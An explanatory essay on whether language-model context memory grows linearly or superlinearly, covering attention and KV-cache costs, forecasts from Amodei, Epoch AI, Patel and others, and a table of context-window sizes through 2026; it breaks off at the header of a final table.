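# The Growth of Context Memory in Language Models: Whether It Is Linear or Superlinear, and What It Implies for Near-Term Capability

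## What context memory is, and three meanings of "linear or superlinear"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Its context memory is everything it can hold and use while it works, without any change to the network: the text it is given, plus any notes or summaries that software feeds back to it later. Forecasters disagree about whether this memory grows linearly or superlinearly, partly because "growth" can refer to the increase in context memory over the years, the computing resources needed for a longer text, or what a model gains from a longer text.

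### Tokens, windows and weights

A token is the unit in which a model takes in text. It can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out in his explainer on context length that two documents with the same number of words can therefore have different numbers of tokens. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, an essay from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, puts a 75,000-word novel at around 100,000 tokens.

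The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model accepts in one pass, as stated by its developer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. In an example of Raschka's, an application reserves 1,500 tokens of a model's 8,192-token window for the answer, which leaves 6,692 for standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents, tool output and the question.

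A model also has knowledge in its weights, the numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) uses made-up names to test whether a model answers from its context or its weights. One prompt states that Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg and then asks where Cxx1h lives. The original model answered Kjheergg with near certainty. A copy given further training answered Kxxh, a city that isn't in the prompt and so must have come from the weights. With some other names, the same copy followed the prompt. Putting a fact into the context makes it available to the model but does not guarantee that the model will use it.

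In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task because of material in its context, without any change to its weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, who used it to mean a model's ability to work out a new task from a few examples or an instruction. How this happens is still only partly understood. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer block (the repeating unit of most current models) with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights. The stored weights don't actually change, and the effect disappears when the context is removed.

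### One prompt, step by step

The prompt "Ana lives in Oslo. Ana lives in" has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token each. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In every layer, the model uses its weights to compute three more lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label in an index, and the value like the entry under that label.

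Attention brings them together by comparing a token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and with the token's own key. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. In dense attention, the standard form, the comparison covers every earlier token. At the last "in" of the prompt, a well-trained model will attend strongly to "Oslo". The link between this Ana and Oslo exists only in the context, not in the model's weights.

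The model first processes the prompt in a phase called prefill, handling all eight tokens in parallel. Each token is compared with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 comparisons per attention head. Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts* counts 9,216 comparisons for every pair of tokens in the largest version of GPT-3, which has 96 layers of 96 heads each.

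Prefill produces a set of probabilities for the ninth token, from which the software picks "Oslo". It also produces the keys and values of all eight prompt tokens in every layer, which the model keeps in the key-value (KV) cache.

The model then begins decoding, producing its output one token at a time. The new token "Oslo" goes through the layers. As *SwiftKV* (2024) describes, the model computes a query, a key and a value for this token alone. It reads the eight stored keys and values from memory, makes nine comparisons, adds the ninth key and value to the cache, and produces the next token, say a full stop. For the full stop, it reads nine entries, makes ten comparisons and stores a tenth entry. It does not keep old queries because they aren't used for later tokens.

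Without a cache, the model would have to process the whole text again at each step. Processing the final full stop would then take 55 comparisons per head, instead of ten with the cache. More generally, the attention work needed to generate *n* tokens grows with *n*³ without a cache and with *n*² with one, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

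In the notation of *Moment-KV* (2026), a prompt of *M* tokens and an answer of *T* tokens fill the cache with *M* + *T* entries. The model rereads the stored entries for each new token it generates. With a million tokens in the window, it reads a million entries in each dense layer for every new token.

The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang et al., 2026) classifies the KV cache as short-term memory. The cache preserves each token in fine detail, with little compression, but it grows with every token and normally lasts no longer than the session. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction by contrasting a frozen model, which computes its context state afresh, with fine-tuning (further training on new material), which writes that material into the weights.

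### Three relations and one invented table

"Linear or superlinear" always compares two quantities. Three comparisons matter for context memory:

- **Length over time:** how the windows that developers offer change from year to year.
- **Cost over length:** how much more computing, storage or money a longer context takes.
- **Capability over length:** how much better a model does its work when it has more context.

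The numbers in the table below are made up. The resource-use columns cover attention only, and each is scaled so that its value at 1,000 tokens is 1.

| Year | Window (thousands of tokens) | Cost of one new token, window full | Cost of reading a full window | Score on some test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 30 |

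A relation is linear if doubling one quantity doubles the other, and superlinear if doubling one quantity more than doubles the other. The computation needed to process one new token is linear in the length of the window. The computation needed to process a full window is superlinear, and more precisely quadratic, because doubling the length quadruples the computation.

Growth is exponential when each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The window in the table doubles every year, so it grows exponentially over time. If it had gained the same 1,000 tokens each year, its growth would be linear. The test score grows logarithmically with the window, the reverse of exponential growth, because each doubling of the window adds the same five points.

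With *t* for the year, *L* for the window in thousands of tokens, *C* for the cost of reading it and *S* for the score, the table comes down to three rules:

*L* = 2ᵗ  *C* = *L*²  *S* = 10 + 5 log₂ *L*

Substituting the rule for *L* into the rule for *S* gives *S* = 10 + 5*t*. The score therefore rises linearly with time but only logarithmically with length, so two people could correctly describe the same column of scores as "linear" and "much less than linear".

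The rules are also independent, so one can change without the others. Suppose developers add 1,000 tokens a year. By year 4 the window is 5,000 tokens, a new token takes 5 units of compute, reading the window takes 25, and the score is about 22. The window grows differently, but compute and score depend on length as before. Now suppose the window grows as it did originally, but a new design keeps a memory of fixed size, so each token takes the same compute however long the text is. Reading the window in year 4 then takes 16 units instead of 256, and the scores don't change. If instead only the score rule changes, and the score rises in proportion to length, the score in year 4 is 160 for the original window and compute.

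Even within one relation, people need to say which quantity they mean. Zhoubian and colleagues write that attention's computation and storage both grow quadratically with length. Storage grows this way only if a program writes out the full table of query-key scores. Raschka notes that FlashAttention, a widely used method, gets exactly the same result without storing that table. The KV cache, which the model must keep, grows linearly. Anthropic uses "linear" differently, to describe how a conversation fills the window turn by turn.

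Capability has a similar problem, which is harder to fix because capability has no natural unit. Suppose each five-point gain on the invented test corresponded to completing tasks that take a person twice as long. The same models would then improve linearly with context length when measured by the hours of work they can complete. A claim about the shape of this curve is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how capability was measured.

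### Why a forecast needs all three

Suppose a user can spend 16 units on reading an input. If prices per unit of computing stay the same, this user can fill 4,000 tokens in year 4, just as in year 2, whatever window the developer offers, and gets a score of 20. Filling the whole year 4 window would take sixteen times their budget and add only ten points. Someone who saw only the window column, with its sixteenfold increase in four years, might expect a great deal more. Whether ten points justify the extra spending depends on what they are worth to the user, which the table doesn't show.

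Leaving out capability is at least as misleading as leaving out cost. Epoch AI covers all three relations in its essay: it extrapolates the growth of context windows, names cost as a bottleneck and expects large gains if models can use much longer contexts. To connect length with work, it supposes that an AI agent records a computer screen twice a second at 250 tokens per image. At that rate of 500 tokens a second, a million tokens cover about half an hour and ten billion cover about eight months. This conversion is linear by construction. It measures how much experience fits into the window, but the essay offers no curve for how much a model would learn from that experience.

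### Stated window, usable length and continual learning

The stated context window is the most input a model accepts. Usable context length is the longest input on which a model still performs a given task at a chosen accuracy, and it can be much shorter. Epoch AI tracks the two separately, using 80% accuracy on two tests as the threshold for usable length.

One reason for the gap lies in training. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said that quality may suffer if a developer serves a model to users at a much longer context length than it used in training. Raschka similarly notes that an engineer can change a configuration value so that a model accepts more tokens than it learned to handle.

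Usable length also depends on the task. A model may be able to find one fact in a long text but fail, at the same length, to combine evidence from distant sections or to follow an early instruction after many later tokens. If a model with a 16,000-token window can do a task reliably only up to 4,000 tokens, the row for year 2 describes it better for that task than the row for year 4.

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill after a model's release. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the term more narrowly, for updates to a model's weights based on what the model encounters at runtime. It treats long contexts, summaries and documentation as ways to manage without such updates. Epoch AI prefers the broad sense and doesn't specify a mechanism.

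*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has a formula that covers both:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for whatever the system stores outside them (notes, saved procedures, records of past cases), *e* for new experience, and *U* for the rule that turns experience into an update. Learning in the narrow sense changes θ. An agent with frozen weights can still learn in the broad sense by changing *s*, as long as software puts the relevant parts of *s* back into the context for the next task.

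A longer window does not by itself carry information between sessions or make a model better at its work. When a session ends, its tokens are gone unless an application saves them and brings them back. Even then, *Continual Learning Exam* points out that a system can carry its state from one task to the next without improving. Two forecasters who expect the same windows may also disagree about whether they amount to continual learning, depending on how they define it. Under the broad definition, a window that stays open for months, and that the model really uses, could count, but under the narrow one the model would still have learned nothing.

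## The main views on how far context memory will grow and what it will bring

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and several independent forecasters think lengthening context is an engineering problem, and they expect longer context to provide much of what continual learning would. Skeptics reply that context windows have already stopped growing quickly and that longer ones would help less than people hope. Others think window length is the wrong thing to focus on, either because models will rely on notes and weight updates for memory or because a lack of memory isn't what limits models. Some people hold more than one of these positions. Amodei, for example, also expects progress on weight updates.

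### Longer context as an engineering problem

Amodei's case, as he put it to Patel in February 2026, rests on four premises:

1. Once trained, models are already very good at learning from what is in their context.
2. A million tokens holds a lot of experience. Amodei guessed that he would need days or weeks to read a million words.
3. Nothing prevents longer contexts from working. Developers have to train models at greater lengths and then learn to serve them to users, and both are engineering problems.
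4. Training already gives models far wider knowledge than any one person has, and that alone may be enough to make them better than people at everything.

He concluded that existing methods may be enough to reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that they will at least get most of the way there. But he described in-context learning as a little weaker and more short-term than the learning people do on the job.

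About half a year earlier, he had made a bolder claim about length in a podcast interview, Kantrowitz's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). He said there was no reason developers couldn't offer a context of 100 million words that same day, roughly the number he thought a person hears in a lifetime. He said they lacked only support for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. He thought such a window would fill many, but not all, of the gaps left by the lack of continual learning.

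He also argued that those gaps matter less than people suppose, because ten million Nobel-level biologists would still make a great many discoveries even if they could never read a new textbook. As a precedent, he pointed to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years before but was solved with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This precedent explains his confidence, but solving one problem is weak evidence that the next will be solved.

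Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion in its essay on long-context inference. It estimates that context windows are growing 30-fold a year and argues that even a fraction of that pace would soon matter. One of its two reasons is continual learning, in which a model keeps its past work in context, including the mistakes it has corrected, and can draw on it for the next problem.

The other reason is that longer contexts would help with RL. On a task such as choosing a research direction, it may take months to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and few attempts will succeed. Longer contexts allow longer attempts, and more capacity for long-context inference allows more of them, which makes it more likely that at least one succeeds and gives the model something to learn from. Models also need long chains of reasoning to check long outputs and to build new practice tasks. On this argument, longer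 context would help produce better weights even if in-context learning is a poor substitute for continual learning.

Epoch AI also addresses the objection that text summaries lose tacit knowledge, which people show in their work but struggle to write down. It answers that a window orders of magnitude larger leaves room for far richer records. A model could use idle time to work through recent experience and connect it with what it already has. Developers could also train a KV cache directly as a dense store of knowledge, with no text in between. The essay doesn't claim that these proposals will work.

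The essay also acknowledges several difficulties. Companies would have to record much more of their work digitally. Models sometimes lose track of what they are doing long before the window is full. High costs kept Google DeepMind from releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window. Better hardware would lower the cost, but researchers would still learn more slowly which of their ideas are good when an experiment has a model working for weeks. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the essay, considers this delay the strongest case for long timelines.

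Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI hardware and timelines, gives a more concrete version of the argument. A person may read or think about 40,000 tokens a day, so three years in a job come to about 44 million tokens, or 44 times the million-token contexts available in 2025. The fast memory in one system of linked AI chips is due to grow about a hundredfold between early 2025 and 2028. RL on checkable tasks can plausibly teach models to make good use of contexts that long. So AI systems with designs much like today's may soon match people at learning a job.

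Nesov doesn't think this requires verbatim recall. It is enough for a model to keep the skill without the exact words, as a person might a year after reading a book. He also says that it isn't clear the approach will work at all, that it probably depends on the job being mostly text, and that it offers no simple way to combine what many copies of a model learn separately.

Nesov had used a figure of 15 million tokens for 500 days of work. Another commenter found this incredibly high for useful recall and, given the gap between advertised and actual performance, doubted that useful length went beyond a few hundred thousand tokens. Nesov agreed that it currently didn't. In 2025 he described his argument as a roadmap for brute-force scaling, saying that older hardware couldn't go that far and RL had barely begun to help. He therefore thought that if useful context length didn't improve, the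 first public signs of failure would probably come in 2026. He expected the next test in 2028 and 2029, with the larger systems. These dates make his view easier to check than most, although he could read a poor result in 2026 as a reason to wait for better hardware.

### The exchange between Amodei and Patel

Patel began by asking why companies build RL environments, simulated settings for practice, to teach models to use Slack and other programs if models learn so well from context. Amodei replied that the aim is generalization, not coverage of every skill. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text generalized poorly, and they began to generalize once developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude linear regression on data it had never seen. He expects training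 on a broad range of RL tasks to lead to similar generalization.

Patel then asked when a model would be able to pick up what his video editors learn in six months about what he and his audience like. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable AI would find that knowledge by looking at earlier interviews, reading the reactions on Twitter, going through the history of edits, and questioning Patel and his staff. One obstacle was that models couldn't yet operate a computer reliably. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

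Patel objected that he has the same trouble with tasks that involve only text. He said models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't help them improve over time as he could an employee. Amodei replied that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, and that users of its coding tool seldom complain that the model is unfamiliar with their code or hasn't spent a year at the company.

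Patel considers programming a special case because a codebase works as an external memory, and he doesn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his own view that if a model can get everything it needs by reading the codebase, it has done in its context window what takes a new employee six months. Programming suggests that context can replace months of learning when the knowledge exists in writing, but it provides little evidence about how much of a video editor's judgment is written down.

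Patel next questioned whether the gains in programming were real. He cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei said the benefit within Anthropic was unambiguous. He estimated the overall speedup from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. His estimate was informal, he heads a company that sells such tools, and he had no measurement comparable to the study's.

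Patel also said that new employees are often of little use for the first few months and then become very valuable. He doubted that AI would change the world much without that kind of growth. Amodei replied with the four premises above. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He said there were several ideas for how to do this and described one, which was to make the context longer.

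That led Patel to ask what Amodei was seeing that made context windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens plausible. He objected that windows had grown from 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 in 2020 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, but had stayed in roughly the same range in the two years or so since. People also report that models get worse at considering everything in a much longer context.

Amodei called it an engineering and inference problem, not a research problem. Providers have to store the whole KV cache and move it in and out of scarce memory. He tentatively attributed the loss of quality to the gap between training and serving lengths described earlier. Neither answer explains why the engineers had made so little progress in two years. Patel also wondered whether training on longer texts would mean fewer examples for the same amount of computing, but moved on before Amodei could respond.

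Patel asked when he would be equally happy with a human editor or an AI, if each had worked with him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years. He called this a hunch, at about 50/50, and put the chance of it happening within ten years at 95% or higher.

### The case that growth is limited and its value overstated

Skeptics point to the same slowdown and argue that memory hardware isn't improving fast enough to restart the earlier growth, and that models handle very long inputs poorly anyway. They add that much of what makes a worker valuable is lost when it's written down. If they are right, models will remain poor substitutes for experienced employees until someone finds another way for the models to learn.

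In April 2026 Patel asked the chip designer Reiner Pope about Amodei's claim. Patel estimated that a model would need 100 million tokens to match an employee who had worked with him for a month, about 80 times the 1.2 million that Nesov's figures give for the same period. Pope said that context windows had risen quickly to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens and then stayed around there, which suggested to him that much longer windows cost too much. The main expense is rereading the KV cache, and he saw no very good way to solve that. He considered sparse attention, in which a model consults only some of the earlier tokens, a big improvement, but a model that consults too few of them gives worse answers.

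Pope and Amodei therefore agree that the KV cache is the obstacle. Pope gives the explanation missing from Amodei's reply, but he infers it partly from the plateau. How flat that plateau is depends on which models one counts. Latent Space's *Context Drought* notes that windows of a million tokens were available by early 2024, but puts context growth over the following two years at just under tenfold, much slower than the improvement in the cost, speed and quality of models.

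The pseudonymous commenter Noosphere89 makes a related argument, presented as the strongest version of the claim that language models won't take over people's jobs. Noosphere89 argues that context windows may not keep growing as they have since 2019, because DRAM, the type of memory chip used to build HBM, isn't improving exponentially. If windows stopped growing, models' in-context learning would remain too weak to replace weight updates, and models would still tend to get stuck in loops, as Claude did when it played Pokémon. Noosphere89 put the probability that language models won't become much better at acting on their own at about 52%, but still expected human-level AI in the 2030s by other routes.

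This doesn't directly contradict Nesov, because engineers can put far more memory into one system by linking more chips, even if each unit of memory gets cheaper only slowly. Very long contexts would then be possible but expensive, and their use would depend on who could afford them.

The argument about value is mostly Patel's. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) compares prompting a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Nobody learns the instrument this way, however good the notes become, because learning it requires blowing, listening and adjusting.

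He has seen models do better than that within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them its suggestions become good. The model loses this sense of his taste when the session ends. Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, doesn't reliably preserve it either. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code often undid improvements that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

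In the essay-writing example, the model did learn from its context, which supports Amodei on that point, but it lost what it had learned when the context was summarized. A window long enough to make summaries unnecessary would avoid that loss, so Patel's complaint counts more against compaction than against long context. Even a complete record might not be enough, since a student who could read every word ever said in a saxophone lesson would still have to practice.

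Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, although he expected companies to release early versions sooner. He also argued there that if AI companies expected models to learn on the job soon, they wouldn't need to spend so much on training them to use web browsers and spreadsheets.

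Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that building a separate training process for every such task in every laboratory wouldn't be worthwhile, whereas a person can learn how a particular laboratory prepares its slides. Amodei's reply about generalization answers the argument about company spending, since practice on a broad range of tasks could be how companies produce a model that learns on the job, but it doesn't show that current models can learn the biologist's task from her instructions.

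In *Context rot*, an article for the newsletter Understanding AI, Lee (2025) responds to Amodei's figure of 100 million words. He accepts that Anthropic could build a window that large, though he says using it might be extremely expensive. But he doubts that it would cover a lifetime. Adults speak around 15,000 words a day, or about 400 million in a lifetime, and presumably hear a similar number. He expects the total to exceed a billion tokens once reading, images and other sensations are included.

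Lee's deeper worry is that models get distracted as their context fills. A model with dense attention processes every token in its context each time it generates a new one, whereas a person writing an article doesn't think about unrelated memories. Lee quotes Anthropic's own researchers, who advise developers to treat context as "a finite resource with diminishing marginal returns". That advice is compatible with Amodei's forecast, which was about what better training could achieve, but it conflicts with the idea that inference is the only thing limiting long context.

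### Memory carried by other means

Window length matters less if a model can learn, in the broad sense described earlier, from notes that software saves and retrieves. The argument for relying on these notes is that models are getting better at using them, so useful memory can keep growing even if windows don't.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts on these grounds that memory of this kind will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The essay treats notes as doing the same job as compaction. A bigger store of notes helps only if the model can tell which ones matter, and the essay reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 still tends to treat notes at the start of its context as important when they aren't. In one example, Claude ignored a note about apples, while Kimi always brought it up.

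*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* concedes that all such memory stays outside the weights, but suggests that this may not be a problem. Airplanes fly without flapping their wings, and large windows, good retrieval and sensible context management might similarly be enough, together, for any practical purpose. This argument combines notes with long windows, so its supporters can agree with much of what Amodei says.

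Others expect models to store some of what they read in their weights through test-time training, in which a model continues training on its context while in use. NVIDIA tested a version called TTT-E2E on models with 3 billion weights, small by current standards. It found no point at which the method stopped scaling with context length, and suggested that researchers might find a basic solution to long context in 2026.

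A system could also learn across many copies of a model. A reader commenting on Patel's December essay suggests that a company's agents could act as a collective that notices which skills it lacks, builds practice tasks, trains on them and updates all its members. The collective might need a thousand times more data than a person, but with tens of thousands of copies gathering it, the collective could still learn faster. The reader makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Patel thinks agents may one day bring what they learn back to a shared model, but he expects diminishing gains because the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to see much that the others missed.

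### Whether memory is what models lack

The commenter TsviBT rejects an assumption that most of these arguments share. He thinks a language model that kept training while it worked, with a similar method and design to today's, would still lack people's ability to quickly find new analogies, create new concepts and rework old ones. It would pick up more partial concepts, but it would need a lot of data and would mostly learn what was already in that data.

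Noosphere89 disagreed, arguing that the lack of long-term memory and weight updates explains nearly everything that language models can't do. People build a large insight out of many small ones and can rely on remembering the early steps, while a model keeps losing them. People also keep making progress on hard tasks, so someone who can't solve a problem in four hours may well solve it in 48, whereas a model's chances seem to collapse beyond a certain difficulty. Noosphere89 attributed the difference to human neurons, which never stop updating.

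TsviBT answered that this shows only that human brains update continually, not that updating makes them intelligent. One could cite many other properties of neurons in the same way. He thinks people who argue like this imagine themselves without some ability and then with it, notice how much it would help, and assume that a model would gain as much. But a person already has the other machinery that makes the ability useful, and a model may not. Another participant objected more narrowly that the persistence Noosphere89 described seems to require better learning, from fewer examples, more than continual learning.

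TsviBT's argument shows a gap in Noosphere89's reasoning, but it doesn't establish that more memory would fail. He said his timelines would shorten considerably if AI systems created new and interesting concepts. By that standard, a longer window that let a model do more office work of a familiar kind would not be evidence against him, even if that work was valuable.

### Five disputed facts

The views part on five points of fact:

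1. **Past growth.** Epoch AI's figure of 30 times a year and the plateau that Patel describes cover overlapping periods, so the answer must depend on which models and dates one counts.
2. **Usable length.** Nesov's forecast needs the length that models can actually use to keep rising, whatever window their developers advertise.
3. **Cost.** Amodei and Pope name the same obstacle, the memory that the KV cache requires, and disagree about whether engineers can overcome it at a price people will pay.
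4. **Substitutes.** If notes, summaries and weight updates preserve what a model has learned, a plateau in windows matters little. If they lose as much as Patel says, it matters a great deal.
5. **Returns to capability.** Amodei expects existing methods, with in-context learning among them, to be enough for most jobs, while TsviBT expects extra memory to add little where the work calls for new concepts.

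## How fast context windows have grown

Between 2018 and late 2026, the context windows of leading models grew from 512 tokens to about a million. Most of that growth came between June 2023 and May 2024, when the longest available window grew about sixtyfold. The largest laboratories have not clearly passed that level since. Epoch AI's estimate of 30-fold growth a year rests largely on the period of rapid growth, and the plateau that Patel raised with Amodei came afterward.

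### Record and flagship windows

The table below lists models whose context windows set a record, along with some prominent models whose windows didn't. The early dates come from a timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026), and most of the dates from 2023 to 2025 come from Epoch AI. The blogger Willison noted several releases as they happened, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*. The figures for current models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Anthropic's *Models overview* page and, for Google's models, a third-party comparison by AI Toolbox (2026).

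| Date | Model | Stated window (tokens) | Multiple of the previous record in this table | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | 512 | – | Eliav |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1,024 | 2 | Eliav |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2,048 | 2 | Eliav |
| Jul 2021 | Codex (OpenAI) | 4,096 | 2 | Eliav |
| Nov 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 4,096 | no record | Eliav |
| Jun 2023 | GPT-4, long version (OpenAI) | 32,000 | 8 | Epoch AI |
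| Jul 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 100,000 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 128,000 | 1.3 | Eliav |
| Nov 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Feb 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, limited preview (Google) | 1,000,000 | 5 | Willison |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2,000,000 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 1,000,000 | no record | Epoch AI |
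| Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10,000,000 | 5 | Epoch AI |
| Apr 2025 | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 1,047,576 | no record | Willison |
| Aug 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, beta (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | no record | Willison |
| Feb 2026 | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 2,000,000 | no record | Eliav |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | no record | Anthropic |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000 | no record | OpenAI |
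| Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,048,576 | no record | AI Toolbox |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | no record | Anthropic |

A list like this depends on which window is counted for each model. When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, Willison recorded three windows: 128,000 tokens for general release, a million for a limited preview, and 10 million in research. The first was smaller than the previous record, set by Claude 2.1, while the second was five times that record and the third was fifty times.

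The dates in the table also partly reflect commercial decisions, because a developer can have a much longer window working than the one it offers. In March 2024, Anthropic gave its Claude 3 models a window of 200,000 tokens but said all three could take more than a million and that it might offer this to selected customers. Seventeen months later, it released a million-token window in public beta for Claude Sonnet 4, at first only to higher-paying customers. Anthropic's overview now lists Sonnet 4 at 200,000 tokens again.

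Developers also count context windows differently. Astra's 1,050,000-token window consists of up to 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. Willison reported that GPT-4.1 could handle 1,047,576 tokens of input alone. If that is right, the longest document OpenAI's flagship accepts became about 12% shorter between April 2025 and September 2026, even though the stated window grew by a fraction of a percent.

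### Doubling every year

Before 2023, context windows grew slowly enough to compare with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *The Context Length Observation*, Rickard noted that the windows of OpenAI's models had doubled every year, on average, for five years. He then proposed a law under which the longest window doubles about every two years, without explaining why this rate is slower than the one he had just described.

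The yearly doubling fits the first few models well. From GPT-1 to Codex, the window grew eightfold in 37 months, or just under twofold a year. But OpenAI then went well over a year without a longer window, so the rate from GPT-1 to GPT-3.5 is only about 1.6-fold a year. Extending the range to GPT-4 Turbo, which Rickard included, raises the rate to about 2.8-fold. All three rates come from one company's models over five and a half years.

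Yearly doubling has been a more accurate forecast than Rickard's law. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens in November 2023, doubling every two years would have produced a window of about 340,000 tokens by September 2026, and doubling every year would have produced about 910,000. Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens. Growth was uneven, because OpenAI had already reached this length with GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

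Eliav fits an exponential curve to the years 2017 to 2026 and reports growth of about 80% a year, with a doubling time of 14 months. This does not agree with the paper's own data, in which context windows grew from 512 tokens to 2 million in nine years. That is about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. At the paper's reported rate, they would have reached only about 104,000 tokens by 2026. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its timeline is more useful than its growth rate.

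### How Epoch AI arrived at 30-fold a year

Epoch AI used 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025. It took the window lengths from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and the release dates from its own database. The calculation has four steps:

1. Keep a model only if its window was among the ten longest on the day of its release. This leaves 38 models.
2. Take the logarithm of each window. Growth by a constant factor then appears as a straight line.
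3. Fit the line log₁₀ *L* = *a* + *bt*, where *L* is the window and *t* the release date in years. The annual growth factor is 10ᵇ, so 30-fold growth corresponds to a slope *b* of about 1.48.
4. Draw 1,000 random samples from the data, repeat the fit on each, and see how much the result varies. In 90% of cases it lay between 10-fold and 50-fold.

The line accounts for 76% of the variation in the logarithm of window length (an R² of 0.76), which is a good fit given that competing companies chose their own release dates. Repeating the fit on Epoch AI's published data for the 38 models gives the same R² and growth of about 26-fold a year, which Epoch AI presumably rounded to 30.

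The estimate doesn't depend on the earliest models. Without the first ten, the fit gives about 33-fold a year. This matters because the rule in step 1 gets stricter over time, which could make growth look faster than it was. At the start, the data contained fewer than ten models, so every new one qualified. Llama 2 counted as a frontier model with 4,000 tokens, a week after Claude 2 came out with 100,000, but by February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not qualify with 200,000.

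Llama 4 Scout could also have inflated the estimate, since its window was five times longer than any other in the data. Without it, the estimate falls only to about 23-fold, because it is just one of 38 models.

The result depends far more on the period. A fit to the frontier models released from 23 May 2024 onward, when Google's million-token models enter the data, gives growth of about 3.4-fold a year, or about 1.3-fold without Scout. These fits use only 13 and 12 models released over less than a year, so neither number is precise. Still, growth had already slowed sharply within Epoch AI's data, which a single straight line through the two years does not show.

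### Running the estimate forward

Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window of 2 million tokens in May 2024. If the longest window had grown 30-fold a year from there, it would have reached about 4.6 billion tokens by the time OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, more than 4,000 times the size of Astra's window. Even growth of 10-fold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, would have produced a window of about 380 million tokens.

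This test is somewhat harsh because Gemini 1.5 Pro was far above the trend when it came out. Epoch AI fitted its line to the ten longest windows, not to the record, and in May 2024 the line was at only about 210,000 tokens. Extending that line to September 2026 is a fairer reading of the estimate and gives about 340 million tokens, which is still more than 300 times Astra's window and 34 times Scout's.

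The 90% range of 10-fold to 50-fold shows how much the estimated rate would vary if a different sample of models had come out under the same trend. It doesn't account for the possibility that the trend would end. Since May 2024, growth has been a small fraction of the 30-fold rate, and by some measures there has been none.

### Record, flagship and typical windows

People who disagree about the recent trend are often looking at different models. The next table follows several series across the same two periods. The growth rates are annual factors, so 1 means no change and below 1 means the window shrank. The dates differ slightly for two series. Anthropic's starts in July 2023, and Google's runs from May 2023 to October 2026.

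| Series | Mid-2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 | Annual factor to May 2024 | Annual factor since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
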